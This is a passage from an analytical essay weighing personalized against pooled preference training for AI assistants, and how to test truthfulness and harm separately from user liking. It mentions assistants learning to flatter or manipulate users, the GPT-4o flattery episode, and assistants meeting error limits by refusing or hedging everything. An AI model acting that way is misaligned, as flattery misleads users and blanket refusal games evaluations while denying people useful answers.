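Developers also have to decide what to do with the differences they find. In the June 2026 position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea argues that training on pooled judgments serves an average user who doesn't exist. If 60 percent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful caveats, a model trained on their combined votes will be direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style will be badly served on all three.

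Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. The paper's evidence is gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can predict a person's own labels or imitate their writing, not whether it gives people answers they prefer. In the research on reward models described earlier, weights based on five of a person's choices predicted slightly worse than the shared preferences alone. Personalization from so little data can therefore harm everyone a little, including people with typical tastes.

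The best argument for averages is that much of what makes an assistant good, such as writing code that runs, is common to nearly all users, and pooled data measure these common qualities far more precisely than one person's votes can. To the related objection that pooled training already works well enough, Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried a personalized alternative. That is a fair point, but in the PRISM-X experiment, people who compared the two preferred the personalized model to the pooled one only slightly. Gârbacea has a stronger reply to those who would improve general capability first, which is that a model that explains things at the wrong level for a user fails that user, however well it does on benchmarks.

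A second objection is that people need shared standards. If everyone has a different assistant, regulators can't easily audit them, and citizens may lose a common source of information. Stray and colleagues provide some evidence for this argument. On every issue, at least one answer earned average approval above 0.60 from both sides, and balanced answers reduced approval by less than 10 percent on average. They conclude that some widely trusted AI models are an essential public good, though they don't think every model has to be neutral. But the reduction was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent for conservatives on abortion. Participants also rated each answer on its own, so the study doesn't show which assistant they would choose if a more agreeable one were available.

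Gârbacea responds with "bounded personalization", in which style and emphasis vary but commitments to accuracy and safety don't. This answers much of the objection, because an auditor can give many personalized versions the same factual and safety tests. It doesn't fully answer it for political topics, where emphasis can determine which side seems right. Gârbacea allows personalization on such topics only with safeguards, including openness and user control.

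Flattery and isolation are harder to answer. An assistant that learns what pleases someone may learn to agree with them, and Gârbacea accepts that it could manipulate people or leave them in a filter bubble, where they meet only views they already hold. Gârbacea replies that pooled training also manipulates people, by pushing everyone towards the same norms. The GPT-4o update is a better reply, since it showed that pooled feedback can produce flattery too. But thousands of people can notice and complain when a company changes one model for everyone, whereas flattery may be much harder to spot if each person's assistant does it differently. Developers who personalize assistants should therefore have a trained panel rate samples from many users' versions for praise and agreement.

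The remaining objection is privacy, because a system can infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data and letting users see, correct and delete their profiles. A simpler solution is for the user to keep the results of a fit test and write a short instruction based on them, such as "be brief and skip the compliments", so the company never needs a profile. This works only for preferences that people can put into words.

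Present evidence supports starting from pooled preferences by default and adjusting an assistant's manner only as far as a person's repeated choices justify. The average preference is often the best first guess, though Gârbacea is right that it shouldn't be the goal.

### What liking may not decide

Both sides of this dispute accept that some matters are not for the individual user to decide. A tenant's preference for short answers mainly affects that tenant, but other people suffer if a user likes false claims about a neighbour or instructions for hurting someone. Nor does a claim about housing law become true because the reader likes it. Truthfulness and harm to others therefore need to be tested separately from user preference.

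Ordinary preference tests are bad at measuring these qualities. In HUMAINE, people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65 percent of comparisons, but only 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner. The researchers suggest that everyday conversations rarely bring out such differences and recommend purpose-built scenarios. On SEAL Showdown, a response 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) longer than the other won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20 percent. Voters may be rewarding thoroughness, or the appearance of it, without checking the facts.

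These tests also need thresholds, because a combined score would let liking make up for errors. Suppose a user in the constructed study rates R at 9 and Q at 6, which convert to 100 and 62.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. R's answers were free of factual errors 90 percent of the time and Q's 97 percent. An equal average of liking and accuracy gives R 95 and Q 80, even though R's answers contained errors more than three times as often. A 5 percent limit on errors would exclude R regardless of how much the user liked it.

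Even if an assistant makes no errors in the test, testers need about 60 randomly chosen answers to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 5 percent, and about 300 to show that it is below 1 percent. Serious harms are rarer still, so testers have to use prompts designed to provoke them.

An answer's manner sometimes affects its truth. The tenant may like Q because it leaves out caveats, but an answer about withholding rent is misleading if it omits the risk of eviction. A subject expert can list the facts that every answer to a question must include, and the user's preferences can then decide how briefly the assistant states them.

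The thresholds are disputed. Sorensen and colleagues define a correct answer as one that someone can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds accept. Under the second part, a false answer could count as correct because it is popular, which a truthfulness test shouldn't allow. Questions of harm often have no agreed answer to check against. The reanalysis of PluriHarms showed that using a different set of raters can reverse the majority's judgment of whether a prompt is harmful.

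People also disagree about limits on content that could harm the users themselves. Gârbacea writes in the text that these limits should be the same for everyone, but the paper's summary table mentions only harm to third parties. An adult who wants blunt information about a risky sport may reasonably object to the stricter rule in the text. The paper proposes setting such limits through open deliberation and giving people a way to contest them, much as legal systems make rules for citizens who disagree.

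An assistant can meet a stricter error limit by refusing to answer or by hedging every claim, so a report should give the refusal rate beside the error rate. It should also publish error counts with the pass marks so that readers can apply their own limits. With a limit of 2 percent instead of 5, none of the three assistants in the constructed study would pass with 95 percent confidence.
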